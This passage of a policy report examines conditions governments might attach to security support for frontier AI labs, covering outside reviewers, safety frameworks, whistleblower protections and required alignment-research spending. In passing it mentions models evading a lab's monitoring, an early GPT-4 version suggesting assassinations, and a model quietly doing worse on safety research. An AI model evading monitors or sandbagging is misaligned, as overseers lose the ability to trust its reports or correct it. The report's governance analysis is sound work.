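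A government could set aside part of its support for reviewers whom the lab neither chooses nor pays. The Federation of American Scientists favors federally funded research centers partly because they do not depend on money from the companies they would assess. Existing centers have strong cybersecurity expertise, but a government would have to make sure they could also judge alignment. Anthropic says that money for evaluators should eventually come from a pooled fund or the government. Neither kind of funding exists yet, so Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture directly for some evaluation work.

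Labs might accept terms like these. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, though none of them could veto the report on the industry as a whole. But METR did not design the pilot to hold companies firmly to account, so it is weak evidence of whether they would accept a reviewer whose findings could cost them money.

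### What a lab can offer as proof

A lab could also give the government a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a particular activity is acceptably safe. Aviation and nuclear power use such arguments. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documents before any lab continues a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behavior. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aircraft or reactors.

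In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI said in November that it divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to outsiders, and requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. Frontier training is done without live internet access. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the system stops the job automatically. Staff can also halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

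Some of this would make good evidence for a support contract. An inspector could order a halt without warning and time the response, or have testers try to reach the internet from a training environment. The reviews should also leave records of who approved each move, what evidence the approvers saw and which objections they overruled. If staff got access to a model before its approval date, the lab would plainly have broken its own rule.

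These checks concern containment and procedure, and OpenAI could pass all of them with a misaligned model. A fast halt limits how long a dangerous job runs, but it cannot undo what the model did before someone noticed. Whether a model is safe enough for the next stage remains a matter of judgment, and the company making that judgment wants to use the model. OpenAI has begun to bring in outside assessors. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first to work inside the company. The pilot program has rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. A government could make continued access for such assessors a condition of support, so that the company could not quietly end the program.

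### Who may change the framework

All of these checks compare a lab's conduct with a document that the lab can rewrite. Calvin complains that the third version of Anthropic's RSP dropped commitments to slow down or stop, regardless of what rivals did, if the company could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei also defends this change as needed flexibility. Competition makes such changes tempting. CSET warns that companies may feel pressure to release models that exceed their own risk thresholds if they expect competitors to release similar ones.

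Freezing the framework would cause other problems. In October, METR's reviewers wanted Anthropic to add to its list of dangers the risk that AI might corrupt the company's own decisions about safety. OpenAI didn't publish its guidelines for safety cases until September. Contracts that froze the two companies' frameworks in June would not have required these improvements, and might have discouraged them.

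To compare the remedies, suppose a lab's framework forbids staff to use a new model until outsiders have tested the monitoring. A rival then announces a breakthrough, and the lab wants to drop the rule and start using its model immediately.

| Remedy | Could the lab start at once? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Notice after the change, as in California | Yes, if it publishes the change and its reasons in time | Officials may learn of the change too late to object |
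| Notice 60 days before | No, it must wait | The lab can still drop the rule after 60 days |
| Consent to any weakening | Only if officials agree | Someone must decide which changes weaken the framework |
| Fixed terms in the support contract | No, if this rule is among them | The terms can go out of date |
| A framework fixed until the support comes up for renewal | No, it must wait for the renewal | Useful changes may have to wait too |
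| A standard set by an outside body | No, unless the standard allows it | No accepted standard exists for keeping AI under control |

For now, a combination of the other remedies looks more workable than an outside standard. An outside standard would be the neatest solution, since the lab could not rewrite it and experts could keep it current, and CSET wants CAISI to become the authoritative source on risk thresholds. But a standard would need a shared understanding of the risk and of how well companies manage it, and Cotra argues that the field still lacks one.

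The contract could fix a few terms that should not go out of date quickly, such as testing before internal use, access for reviewers and a minimum level of weight security. The lab could change its thresholds and test methods after giving notice, and could strengthen anything immediately. It would need officials' consent only to weaken a fixed term, so they would not have to rule on every edit. Such rulings take expertise because it is not always obvious whether a change weakens a framework. One example is Anthropic's revision, before its August report, of its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

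Officials would also need a deadline. OpenAI's blueprint proposes that if CAISI fails to evaluate a model on time, the developer should be able to release it without penalty. But when a lab asks to weaken a safeguard, it would be safer to keep the existing term in force until officials answer. Since their delay would put the lab at a disadvantage, it could fairly ask for a quick decision when a rival without similar safeguards was overtaking it. A lab that found even this too restrictive could decline the larger support and keep full control of its framework, subject to the law.

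## What would whistleblower protections add?

Employees may see problems that never reach a lab's records or its outside reviewers, so they could help a government learn whether the lab is keeping the promises it made in return for support. But security support can also make it harder for employees to speak up.

### Secrecy and disclosure

Strong security reduces the number of people who could witness a problem. If a lab limits access to its model weights to thirty people, in line with what some of RAND's experts wanted, it can probably guess which of them reported one. An employee with a clearance could also lose it, along with the job that depends on it, and may commit a crime by describing classified work to the wrong person. This link between security support and the risks of whistleblowing is an inference, since most of the writing on AI whistleblowers is about ordinary commercial secrecy.

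Commercial secrecy already strongly deters whistleblowing. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts how Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter calling for a "right to warn." They complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks they feared came from legal conduct.

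However, disclosures could leak the secrets that security support exists to protect. An employee who tells a reporter how a model evaded the lab's monitoring may also reveal to a foreign intelligence service how the monitoring works. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, strongly favor new protections but warn that an overly broad law might let disgruntled employees give technical secrets to competitors with impunity.

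The usual approach is to protect reports only when they go to someone who can lawfully receive them and act on them, such as a manager, a regulator or a member of Congress. The recipient also has to understand the problem and, if the material is classified, hold a clearance. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide from the nonprofit AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), recommends that any agency receiving such reports have technical AI expertise or ready access to it. A support agreement could name an office that can lawfully receive the reports, understand them and act on them. It should not be the office that runs the support program, because that office has an interest in the program looking successful.

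AIWI has taken two positions on protecting employees who go public. Its guide advises against such protection in the United States because it would be unprecedented there. In the same month, the group proposed protecting public disclosures if official channels had failed or would be futile, or if the danger was imminent and serious, but never disclosures of classified information. Much of the relevant evidence at a lab with government security support might be classified, so official channels would have to work well under either position.

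### Federal contractors and grantees

Some lab employees may already have federal protection. Section 4712 of *Title 41* of the U.S. Code forbids federal contractors, grantees and their subcontractors to punish employees for reporting what they reasonably believe is evidence of:

- gross mismanagement of a federal contract or grant;
- gross waste of federal money;
- an abuse of authority in connection with a federal contract or grant;
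- a danger to public health or safety that is substantial and specific;
- a violation of law, rule or regulation related to a federal contract or grant.

The employee may report to Congress, an inspector general (an agency's internal watchdog), the Government Accountability Office, the officials who oversee the contract or grant, law enforcement, a court, or company staff responsible for dealing with misconduct, but the list does not include journalists.

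An employee who faces retaliation has three years to complain to the agency's inspector general. If the agency denies relief or does nothing for 210 days, the employee can sue the company in federal court and ask for a jury. Remedies include reinstatement, back pay, damages and legal costs, and no employment contract can waive them.

Four of the five grounds concern federal money or contracts, but the text doesn't limit the danger ground in this way. A lab that sells a single model to a government department might therefore be barred from retaliating against employees who report dangers from any of its models, although a court could read the law more narrowly.

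Section 4712's exceptions for intelligence work matter a great deal here because the NSA would probably provide some of the security support. The law does not apply to the intelligence agencies themselves. It also excludes employees of their contractors and grantees if the report relates to an intelligence agency's activities, or if the employee discovered the problem while the company was providing services to the agency. For example, if a lab's contract with the NSA includes test attacks on its network, an engineer who reports that a test attack disabled a safety monitor has no protection under section 4712. If the engineer reports that the lab mishandled a commercial model, the exception probably doesn't apply, unless the engineer discovered the problem during work for the NSA. Separate federal rules protect some intelligence contractors who report to inspectors general or to the congressional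 intelligence committees.

Under another provision, a company cannot excuse a reprisal by saying that an executive branch official asked for it, unless the official gave a binding order and had the authority to do so. So a lab that took an engineer off a secure project at an official's suggestion could still be liable. If the government withdrew the engineer's clearance and ordered the lab to end her access, the lab would have a much better defense.

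It is unclear whether section 4712 covers a lab that receives only in-kind help, because the section does not define "contractor" or "grantee." According to the summary in PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §4701*, a parallel law for the Defense Department defines a contractor as a person awarded a contract and a grantee as a person awarded a grant. Under those definitions, a lab that received threat intelligence or staff vetting through an informal arrangement would be neither, and section 4712 would probably not protect its employees unless the lab also had an ordinary federal contract or grant. A government could remove the doubt by providing the help under a formal contract or by adding a small grant.

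### State laws

California's general whistleblower statute protects employees who report violations of law. The state's frontier AI law, SB 53, also protects some reports of danger, but only if the danger risks killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Ganz and Koch add that SB 53 counts only certain ways a model could cause such harm, and they would prefer a law that covered all of them.

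New York's general whistleblower law has a lower threshold and protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A 2025 Colorado bill proposed something similar for AI workers. According to LawAI's comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), it covered activities that an employee reasonably believed posed a "substantial risk to public safety or security," even if the developer had broken no law.

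SB 53 also requires labs to tell employees about their rights and to give them an anonymous way to report problems internally. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the new Illinois law will do the same. An anonymous channel is less useful when only thirty people could have known about the problem, so employees at a lab with very strict access rules would also need strong protection against reprisals.

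### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Congress has often written whistleblower laws for particular industries, including nuclear energy in 1978. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would do the same for AI. Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, whether or not their company had dealings with the government.

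They could report three kinds of problem to regulators, law enforcement, Congress or someone at the company with power to act:

1. A security failure that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI.
2. A violation of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI.
3. A company's failure to "appropriately respond" when AI creates a "substantial and specific danger" to national security or to the public's health or safety.

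The threshold for protection is much lower for security than for safety. Any lapse that "could potentially allow" a theft would qualify, however unlikely the theft, whereas an employee worried about a model's behavior would have to identify both a serious danger and a poor response to it. Even people who favor security-only conditions have good reason to want the security protection, because it would help the government find out whether a lab was securing its weights.

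An employee would complain first to the Labor Department and could go to court if the department had not decided within 180 days. The employee would have to show only that the report contributed to the retaliation. An employee who won would get the job back, twice the lost pay with interest, and damages, including legal fees. Companies could not use a confidentiality agreement to waive these rights or force the dispute into arbitration.

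The bill does not mention classified information. It protects only a "lawful act," so an employee who gave secrets to an official who lacked the right clearance would presumably not be protected.

The Senate bill and its House companion were still pending in September 2026, according to Smulison's *The Future of AI Regulation*, an article for the National Whistleblower Center. Both will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends on January 3, 2027. In June, Grassley and Democratic Senator Chris Coons also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Sayidali and colleagues consider the best chance of a vote.

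### Proposed changes

AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), a think tank, support the bill but want to strengthen it. In July, they set out joint proposals in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026).

They would remove the words about failing to respond appropriately. The phrase has no precedent in federal whistleblower law, and it would make an employee prove both that a danger existed and that the company handled it badly. A company could point to almost any response, however superficial, and argue that the employee had no protection. Federal employees have been protected for decades when they report "substantial and specific" dangers, without having to prove that the danger was handled badly.

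Another change would protect outsiders who examine a lab's unreleased models under a written agreement with the lab. Many evaluators work for independent organizations and receive no pay from the lab, so the bill as introduced would not protect them from its retaliation. The change matters for any support agreement that relies on outside reviewers, because a lab could punish an inconvenient finding by ending the reviewer's access.

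Gitau and colleagues also want the law to state that lost equity counts toward back pay. They cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic engineers, with 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. For an engineer at that median who receives half her pay in equity and is out of work for a year, double back pay would be about $557,000 if it covered only salary and about $1.1 million if it included equity. Someone whose earlier equity the company can take back could lose even more.

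Their other proposals include:

- **State law.** The bill would cover violations of state laws on AI as well as federal law.
- **Silencing agreements.** A company would break the law by imposing an agreement that discouraged protected reports, even if it never enforced the agreement. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) already has such a rule for financial whistleblowers.
- **Timing.** If a company punished an employee within 90 days of a report, courts would presume retaliation unless the company proved otherwise.
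- **Visas.** A foreign employee could stay and work in the United States while a complaint was pending.
- **Penalties.** A company could pay up to 1 percent of its worldwide revenue for each violation, or $50 million if its revenue was $5 billion. Managers who deliberately retaliated could go to prison.

The visa proposal is especially relevant to security support because strict vetting already gives foreign staff reason to worry about their position. An employee whose right to stay in the country depends on the lab also has a lot to lose by reporting it.

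The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, is considerably narrower. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, it would protect employees and contractors who report violations of federal AI law. It has no separate protection for reports of danger. Its remedies resemble those in Grassley's bill. Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework* notes that it would cover workers at any employer, not only frontier labs.

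However, the draft would create more federal duties that developers could violate, because it would require large developers to follow their published safety frameworks. It would also block state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, and the block would last three years. The Future of Privacy Forum expects this to affect California's SB 53 and the Illinois law most. If the whistleblower provisions in those laws were also blocked, employees could lose SB 53's protection for reporting catastrophic risks without getting an equivalent one.

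### The skipped test

Suppose a lab in California receives a federal grant to build a secure data center. The grant agreement requires that, before staff start using each new model, outsiders test whether it can evade the lab's monitoring. No law requires the test, and the lab's published safety framework does not mention it. A rival announces a breakthrough, the lab skips the test, and an engineer on the safety team finds out. She reports it to the inspector general of the agency that awarded the grant, and the lab fires her.

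The engineer doesn't know whether the model is dangerous, which makes her case harder than the one Bullock and Arnold describe. In their case, a lab runs a test, learns that its model can carry out devastating cyberattacks and then misrepresents the results, so an employee can point to a specific danger. The engineer can say only that nobody checked, and a court might call her fears speculative.

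| Protection | If only the grant agreement requires the test | If the lab's published framework requires it too |
|---|---|---|
| Section 4712 | Probably, as gross mismanagement of the grant or an abuse of authority | Probably, for the same reasons |
| California law | Only if she reasonably fears a catastrophe | Yes, because SB 53 requires the lab to follow its framework |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Only if she reasonably believes there is a substantial and specific danger and a poor response to it | The same, because the lab has broken only a state law |
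| The same bill with the AIWI and CARMA changes | Only if she reasonably believes there is a substantial and specific danger | Yes, as a report of a state-law violation |
| Great American AI Act draft | No | Yes, because following the framework would be a federal duty |
| A funding condition that protects reports of any breach of the agreement | Yes, while the condition applies | Yes, while the condition applies |

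Section 4712 is more useful here than the bills written for AI because it protects employees who report gross mismanagement of a federal grant. The lab could still argue that missing one test is not "gross" mismanagement. If the lab had received only in-kind help and had no other federal contract or grant, section 4712 would probably not protect the employee. A colleague in New York could have state protection without fearing a catastrophe, but would still need to identify a specific danger.

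Removing the "appropriately respond" language would help the engineer less than the employee in Bullock and Arnold's case, because the engineer lacks evidence of the danger itself. She would be better off if the agreement required a senior manager to certify in writing that each test had taken place. Knowingly giving a federal agency a false certificate could be a crime, which she could then report as a violation of federal law under either federal proposal.

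### A funding condition or a statute

A government could also write protections into its support agreements. An agreement could cover the engineer by protecting anyone who reports a breach of its terms, even if the breach is neither dangerous nor illegal. It could extend the same protection to outside evaluators, treat the loss of equity as retaliation, and specify which cleared officials may receive classified reports.

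Few labs seem likely to turn down support because it requires whistleblower protections. Bullock and Arnold point out that a law like Grassley's does not block product releases or prescribe any safety practice, and only requires companies not to retaliate. They had seen no substantial industry opposition to the bill by mid-2025. A government could therefore include whistleblower protections in the basic tier of support as well as the larger one. The basic tier includes vetting and classified warnings, which bring some of the secrecy that makes the protections necessary.

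The benefits are harder to estimate. Ganz and Koch cite research crediting whistleblowers with uncovering 40 percent of fraud in other industries, compared with 16.5 percent for internal audits. But fraud usually breaks a clear law and leaves a trail of payments. Financial whistleblowers can also earn large rewards, and the SEC had paid out more than $2.2 billion by mid-2025. None of the federal AI proposals includes a reward program.

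A statute would protect employees at every lab, including labs that refused government support to avoid scrutiny. It would also let them sue over retaliation. If a lab broke a funding condition against retaliation, the government could withhold money or end the support, but an engineer the lab had fired would not automatically get a remedy. The government could address this by requiring labs to include the same protection in their employment contracts, so that employees could enforce it themselves.

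Funding conditions also end with the funding. A lab might wait until its grant expired and then dismiss the engineer, or leave the program when it expected an embarrassing report. The agreement should therefore continue to protect anyone who made a report during the support period. Grassley's bill allows up to six years to sue after a reprisal, and a support agreement could forbid reprisals for the same period after the support ends.

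## Can a government require spending on alignment research?

A support agreement could require a lab to spend a set amount on alignment research. Such a term would be easy to write, but it would be much harder to ensure that the money pays for research the lab would not have done anyway. Most of the evidence on this comes from voluntary pledges and public research grants, so applying it to security support is an inference.

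### Four forms of the requirement

| Form | Example | How a lab could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the research budget | Spend 10 percent of research money on alignment | Count product work as alignment |
| Share of computing power | Give alignment researchers 10 percent of the lab's computing power | Supply old chips, or leave most of it to the last year |
| Matching contribution | Add a dollar of alignment spending for each dollar of public support | Count money it already planned to spend |
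| Payment into an independent fund | Pay $100 million a year to a fund the lab does not control | Cut its own alignment research by the same amount |

If the government required a lab to spend a share of its budget or computing power on alignment research, the amount would grow with the lab, so the government would not have to renegotiate it as the lab expanded. Computing power may be more useful to researchers than money, because many alignment experiments involve running or training large models. The government could instead require the lab to match the support it receives, so that its contribution grows with that support. Matching suits a cash grant, but in-kind help would first need a price, and nobody knows how to price help such as a classified warning.

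The fund is the easiest of the four terms to check, since an official only has to confirm that the payment arrived. Small pooled funds already exist. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects that shared more than $5 million. Unlike the Foundation for American Innovation's compulsory venture, none of the four terms would make rival labs do research together.

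### Calls for a third

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They cited estimates that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications dealt with safety. They did not calculate how much research the problems need, so the one-third figure is best read as a demand for a large change in priorities.

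The proposed one-third spending target would also cover much more than alignment, including work on bias, tests for dangerous capabilities, and defenses against misuse. A lab could meet the target with useful work in these areas and still do little to find out whether its models pursue goals nobody intended.

In the same month, scientists from China, the United States, Britain and other countries made a similar demand after a meeting at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. Their statement, in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), asked leading developers to commit at least a third, and governments to fund academic and nonprofit research on AI safety and governance in at least the same proportion.

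More recent proposals focus on computing power. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, describes one from the AI Futures Project that would set minimum shares of computing power for customers and for transparent safety research. Like the calls of 2023, this proposal does not offer labs security support in return.

### OpenAI's pledge of a fifth

In July 2023, a few months before those calls, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team led by Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike. Its task was to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised to dedicate 20 percent of "the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over those four years.

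The company disbanded the team in May 2024, after both leaders resigned. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that it never received anything close to 20 percent. Executives repeatedly turned down its requests for chips, including requests for spare capacity between quarterly budgets. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker in 2026 put the team's share at about 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware.

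OpenAI later told US senators that it was still upholding the commitment, which it said had always covered safety work across the company. The original announcement gives some support to this account of the commitment's scope, since OpenAI said there that many teams would contribute. But OpenAI promised the computing power for aligning superintelligent systems, which is a narrower purpose than safety in general.

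There is strong evidence that the team did not get enough resources. Whether OpenAI as a whole has broken its promise is harder to establish, because outsiders would need figures for every other team and the four-year period does not end until July 2027. A government that accepted such a promise in exchange for a secure data center could have trouble proving a breach.

Much of the difficulty comes from the wording of OpenAI's promise, which covered 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023. That amount was fixed, so it would shrink as a share of the total as the company grew. For example, a lab with 100,000 chips that promises 20 percent of them has committed 20,000 chips. If it later has a million chips, those 20,000 are only 2 percent of the total.

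The schedule was vague too. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it would get 20 percent each year, 5 percent a year for four years, or very little until the last year. A support agreement could avoid these problems by requiring a percentage of the lab's current computing power every year. It should also name the teams that receive the computing power. Chips should be measured by performance so that a lab could not meet the target with hardware nobody else wanted.

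### Safer or only more useful

Requiring a lab to spend a clear percentage on alignment research is of little use if the lab decides what counts. Alignment research can also make a model easier to sell as well as safer, because customers pay for models that do as they are asked. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) warn in *Safeguarding the safeguards* that public support for alignment may replace work that companies would have done for commercial reasons.

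OpenAI first trained GPT-4 on human feedback to be as helpful as possible, then trained it again to make it less harmful. A tester who used the version between the two rounds found that it tried to satisfy any request, however terrible. When he posed as an anti-AI radical, it suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named some. A lab could describe both rounds as alignment, although the first made the model more dangerous in the hands of a malicious user.

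Test results don't settle the matter either. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) studied whether safety benchmarks measure anything different from general ability. They gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score based on 12 tests of skills such as mathematics and common sense. They then compared the models' ranking on that score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100 percent would mean the two rankings were identical.

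MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations used to judge how well answers match human preferences, had a 78.7 percent correlation with capability. Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, had a 62.1 percent correlation. The capability tests had an average correlation with one another of 67.5 percent. A lab could therefore raise its score on either preference test by training a larger model and present the result as progress on alignment, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing."

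They found that scores on many other safety benchmarks correlated highly with general capability, and that it was hard to predict which ones would. The models they tested are now old, and a low correlation does not show that a benchmark measures anything important. The method also applies only to benchmarks, whereas a government would have to judge research projects, some of which have no benchmark. Even so, officials could reasonably refuse to count a project whose only measured result was a better score on a test that tracks general capability.

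Everything else would require expert judgment. Guest and colleagues recommend favoring work that greatly reduces large-scale risks relative to how much it increases the model's usefulness. Research on whether a model can deceive its monitors would probably qualify. Training a coding assistant to follow instructions more closely probably would not, even though it fits the usual definition of alignment.

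Spending may also overstate how much work was done. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done worse on some safety research without disclosing it.

### What labs spend now

A government would need to know what a lab already spends on alignment research to tell whether a requirement had changed anything. In *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* (May 2026), Frazier and Rozenshtein wrote that it was unclear what share of OpenAI's resources went to alignment and related research. They thought the share was probably small, but they inferred this from the fact that labs have been moving resources toward their most profitable uses and did not measure it.

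Figures for computing power in general are better. Gan cites estimates that research and development took about three quarters of OpenAI's spending on computing power in 2024 and about half in 2025. Anthropic's filing to go public implies that at least 73 percent of its spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers. That includes research, but also free users and the company's internal use of its models.

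None of these figures separates safety research from other work. The filing describes Anthropic's computing power as "a single, fungible pool," which suggests that a lab could easily move chips between projects after an inspection. A sensible first condition would require the lab to report its past safety spending to an auditor, using an agreed definition, before anyone chose a required percentage.

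### What a 10 percent rule would buy

Suppose a lab has a research budget of $10 billion and the government requires it to spend 10 percent, or $1 billion, on alignment. If the lab already spent $700 million on alignment and relabels $200 million of product work as alignment research, it needs only $100 million of new research to comply. The rule's additionality is therefore $100 million, a tenth of the sum a minister might announce.

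The result would vary greatly among labs with the same budget:

| | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already spent on alignment | $700 million | $100 million | $1.2 billion |
| Product work relabeled | $200 million | $200 million | None |
| New research the rule buys | $100 million | $700 million | None |

The rule would add the most alignment spending at Lab B, which would also have the most reason to turn down the support. At Lab A, the rule may add even less than the estimated $100 million. It would add nothing if the lab already planned to raise its alignment spending to $800 million.

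The support could also help capability research more than alignment. If it freed $300 million for Lab A to train larger models, capability research would gain three times as much as alignment. Jensen and colleagues describe this danger in their model.

The government could instead require each lab to spend $300 million more than it did the year before, using the same definition. Relabeling would be easier to spot, because an auditor could compare the two years project by project. But Lab B could stop at $400 million while Lab C had to reach $1.5 billion, so the rule would be hardest on the lab that had already spent the most. Labs that expected such a rule might also delay new alignment work until the government had recorded their starting point. They would gain less by delaying if the starting point were an average of several past years.

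### Early spending

The benefit of alignment research also depends on when a lab does it. Gan models a lab during a period of very fast AI progress. At the start, half of its computing power goes to capability research, an assumed 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. If nothing changes, the chance of catastrophe is the same illustrative 75 percent as in Gan's model of competing labs.

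Gan then lets the lab take computing power from customers, as long as they lose no more than 11.5 percent of the value they would have received during the period. With a constant share, the lab can put 14.8 percent of its computing power into safety, which cuts the chance of catastrophe to 57.7 percent. If it puts more than a third into safety at first and reduces the share later, the chance falls to 51 percent with the same loss to customers. This works better because what researchers learn early makes every later stage safer, and computing power is worth less to customers while the models are still weak.

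A support agreement could follow this pattern by requiring the largest share of the spending in its first year. A promise that lets a lab leave most of its spending to the end, as OpenAI's pledge did on one reading, gets the timing wrong.

The model also allows for safety research that speeds up capability research. Without this side effect, a regulator who must fix a constant share without knowing how productive safety research is loses at most 0.15 percentage points of risk. If the side effect exists and the regulator does not know it, the loss can reach 5.9 points in the main case, because safety research that also advances capability costs customers less and an informed regulator would have required more of it. Work that serves both purposes can therefore still deserve credit if it improves safety.

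### Paying independent researchers

Governments can avoid much of the trouble with labs' accounts by paying for alignment research directly. The largest example described here is the Alignment Project, an international fund led by the UK AI Security Institute. According to the institute's *The Alignment Project*, the fund has awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, mostly in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. Its backers include the Canadian and Australian governments, charities and several AI companies.

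Far more researchers applied for alignment funding than received it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries, of which 101 reached the final stage. One successful applicant was LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio. It is designing a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could help control AI systems. A Stanford group is trying to make the results of training easier to predict.

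The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* gives the funder close control over each project. Universities, nonprofits and companies may apply, though companies face additional terms. Applicants must set out deliverables, a timeline and a budget. The fund normally pays monthly in arrears, after the researchers report on their milestones, and checks a final report against the agreed outcomes. Auditing one such project is far simpler than deciding which spending in a $10 billion budget counts as alignment research.

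The project's £27 million is small by a frontier lab's standards, about $36 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its own contribution. Even with its leaks, the 10 percent rule at Lab A would buy almost three times as much research. Public funding can also stop. In February 2026 the UK government promised a second round that summer (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*), but the project's website now says a similar program is unlikely in 2026.

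Funding research directly is better than requiring labs to fund it when the research doesn't need their most advanced models, or when its findings could embarrass them. Direct funding also doesn't depend on labs' consent, so a lab can't block it by refusing security support. Independent researchers can pursue ideas that companies neglect. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) found two company papers on designing systems to be safe from the start, and none on safety when many AI systems interact. It suggests that outside funders support different research than the companies do.

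OpenAI accepts much of this argument. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which announced a $7.5 million grant to the Alignment Project, it says labs have no comparative advantage in many useful kinds of inquiry. It also says its money does not influence which projects are funded. But the fund's guidance allows each backer to score applications by its own criteria. If a government required labs to pay into a fund, it should not let them score applications this way.

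Prizes are another way to avoid paying for relabeled work. IFP's *Catalyzing a Golden Age* (2025) recommends them for interpretability, the study of how a model produces its outputs. It also recommends advance market commitments, in which the government promises to buy a solution that meets set criteria. Either way, the government pays only for success. But someone must first define success, which is easier for a tamper-resistant chip than for an aligned model.

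### What only labs can do

Some alignment research has to happen inside a lab. OpenAI points to work that depends on frontier models and large amounts of computing power. For example, Anthropic's method for translating a model's internal processes into ordinary language takes vast amounts of computing power, as Frazier and Rozenshtein note. Only the lab can test a new training method on its next frontier model before release and adopt the method if it works.

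A government could ask labs for access to their models instead of spending on alignment research. *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025) proposes a research consortium in which companies contribute computing credits and model access in return for working with government-funded researchers and getting early use of the results. Access is easier to verify than a budget share, because researchers who didn't get it would complain. The proposed consortium is voluntary, and making participation a condition of security support is this report's inference.

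Strict security would make such access harder to arrange, but a government that already vets a lab's staff could vet the outside researchers too.

For the most expensive kinds of support, the best deal may combine this access with a payment from the lab into an independent fund. One percent of a $10 billion research budget would provide $100 million, as much as the 10 percent rule adds at Lab A. The lab could still cut its own alignment research to offset the payment, so it would have to keep reporting its spending to an auditor. It would also make sense for the contract to reserve a minimum share of computing power for experiments that only the lab can run, and to specify the teams and the yearly amounts.

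## Have conditions on public support changed what companies do?

A condition on security support is worth having only if it changes what labs do. Governments have attached conditions to contracts, licenses and grants in other industries for decades. Many companies changed their practices, while others agreed to the terms and carried on much as before. The outcome often depended on whether anyone checked that companies complied. Hardly any of this evidence concerns AI, so applying it to frontier labs is an inference.

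### RAND's comparison

In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared US programs that require or persuade companies to follow common security standards. The seven programs they count (one of their tables lists eight) cover nuclear plants, chemical plants, the electric grid, payment cards, health records, cloud services for federal agencies, and defense contractors that hold classified or other sensitive information. In early 2025, they also asked 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity which protections labs find hardest and where government could help.

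Few of the people interviewed worked at an AI lab, and some federal experts were reluctant to take part because a new administration was taking office. A bigger limitation is that little public data exists on how secure the companies in the case studies became, so the RAND team could not say which program produced the best security. For the most part, they could compare only whether companies followed the rules, and a company that follows every rule can still be vulnerable to theft.

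Mitch and colleagues conclude that a program needs four elements, and that compliance suffers when any of them is weak.

| Element | What it involves | A case where it was weak |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership and capacity | A body with legal power, staff and expertise | The health department's staff for investigating breaches of patient privacy fell by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023, while complaints rose |
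| Security requirements | Clear standards that fit the industry | Homeland Security left its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants unchanged for more than a decade, and some plants found it irrelevant |
| Verification | Audits, tests or monitoring | Some approved scanning tools for payment-card systems missed known flaws, so businesses with serious weaknesses received certificates |
| Enforcement | Penalties, or the loss of a benefit | The electricity industry's own standards body could not punish utilities, and some did not fully follow its rules until Congress gave it that power in 2005 |

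The chemical program lost its enforcement powers in 2023 because the law behind it expired. A condition written into a statute can therefore lapse too, though this takes longer than revoking an executive order.

### Carrots and sticks

Nuclear operators face the strongest penalty, because regulators can suspend or revoke the license they need to run a plant. Health care providers face fines, and the government publishes a list, which the industry calls the "wall of shame," of privacy breaches that affect more than 500 people.

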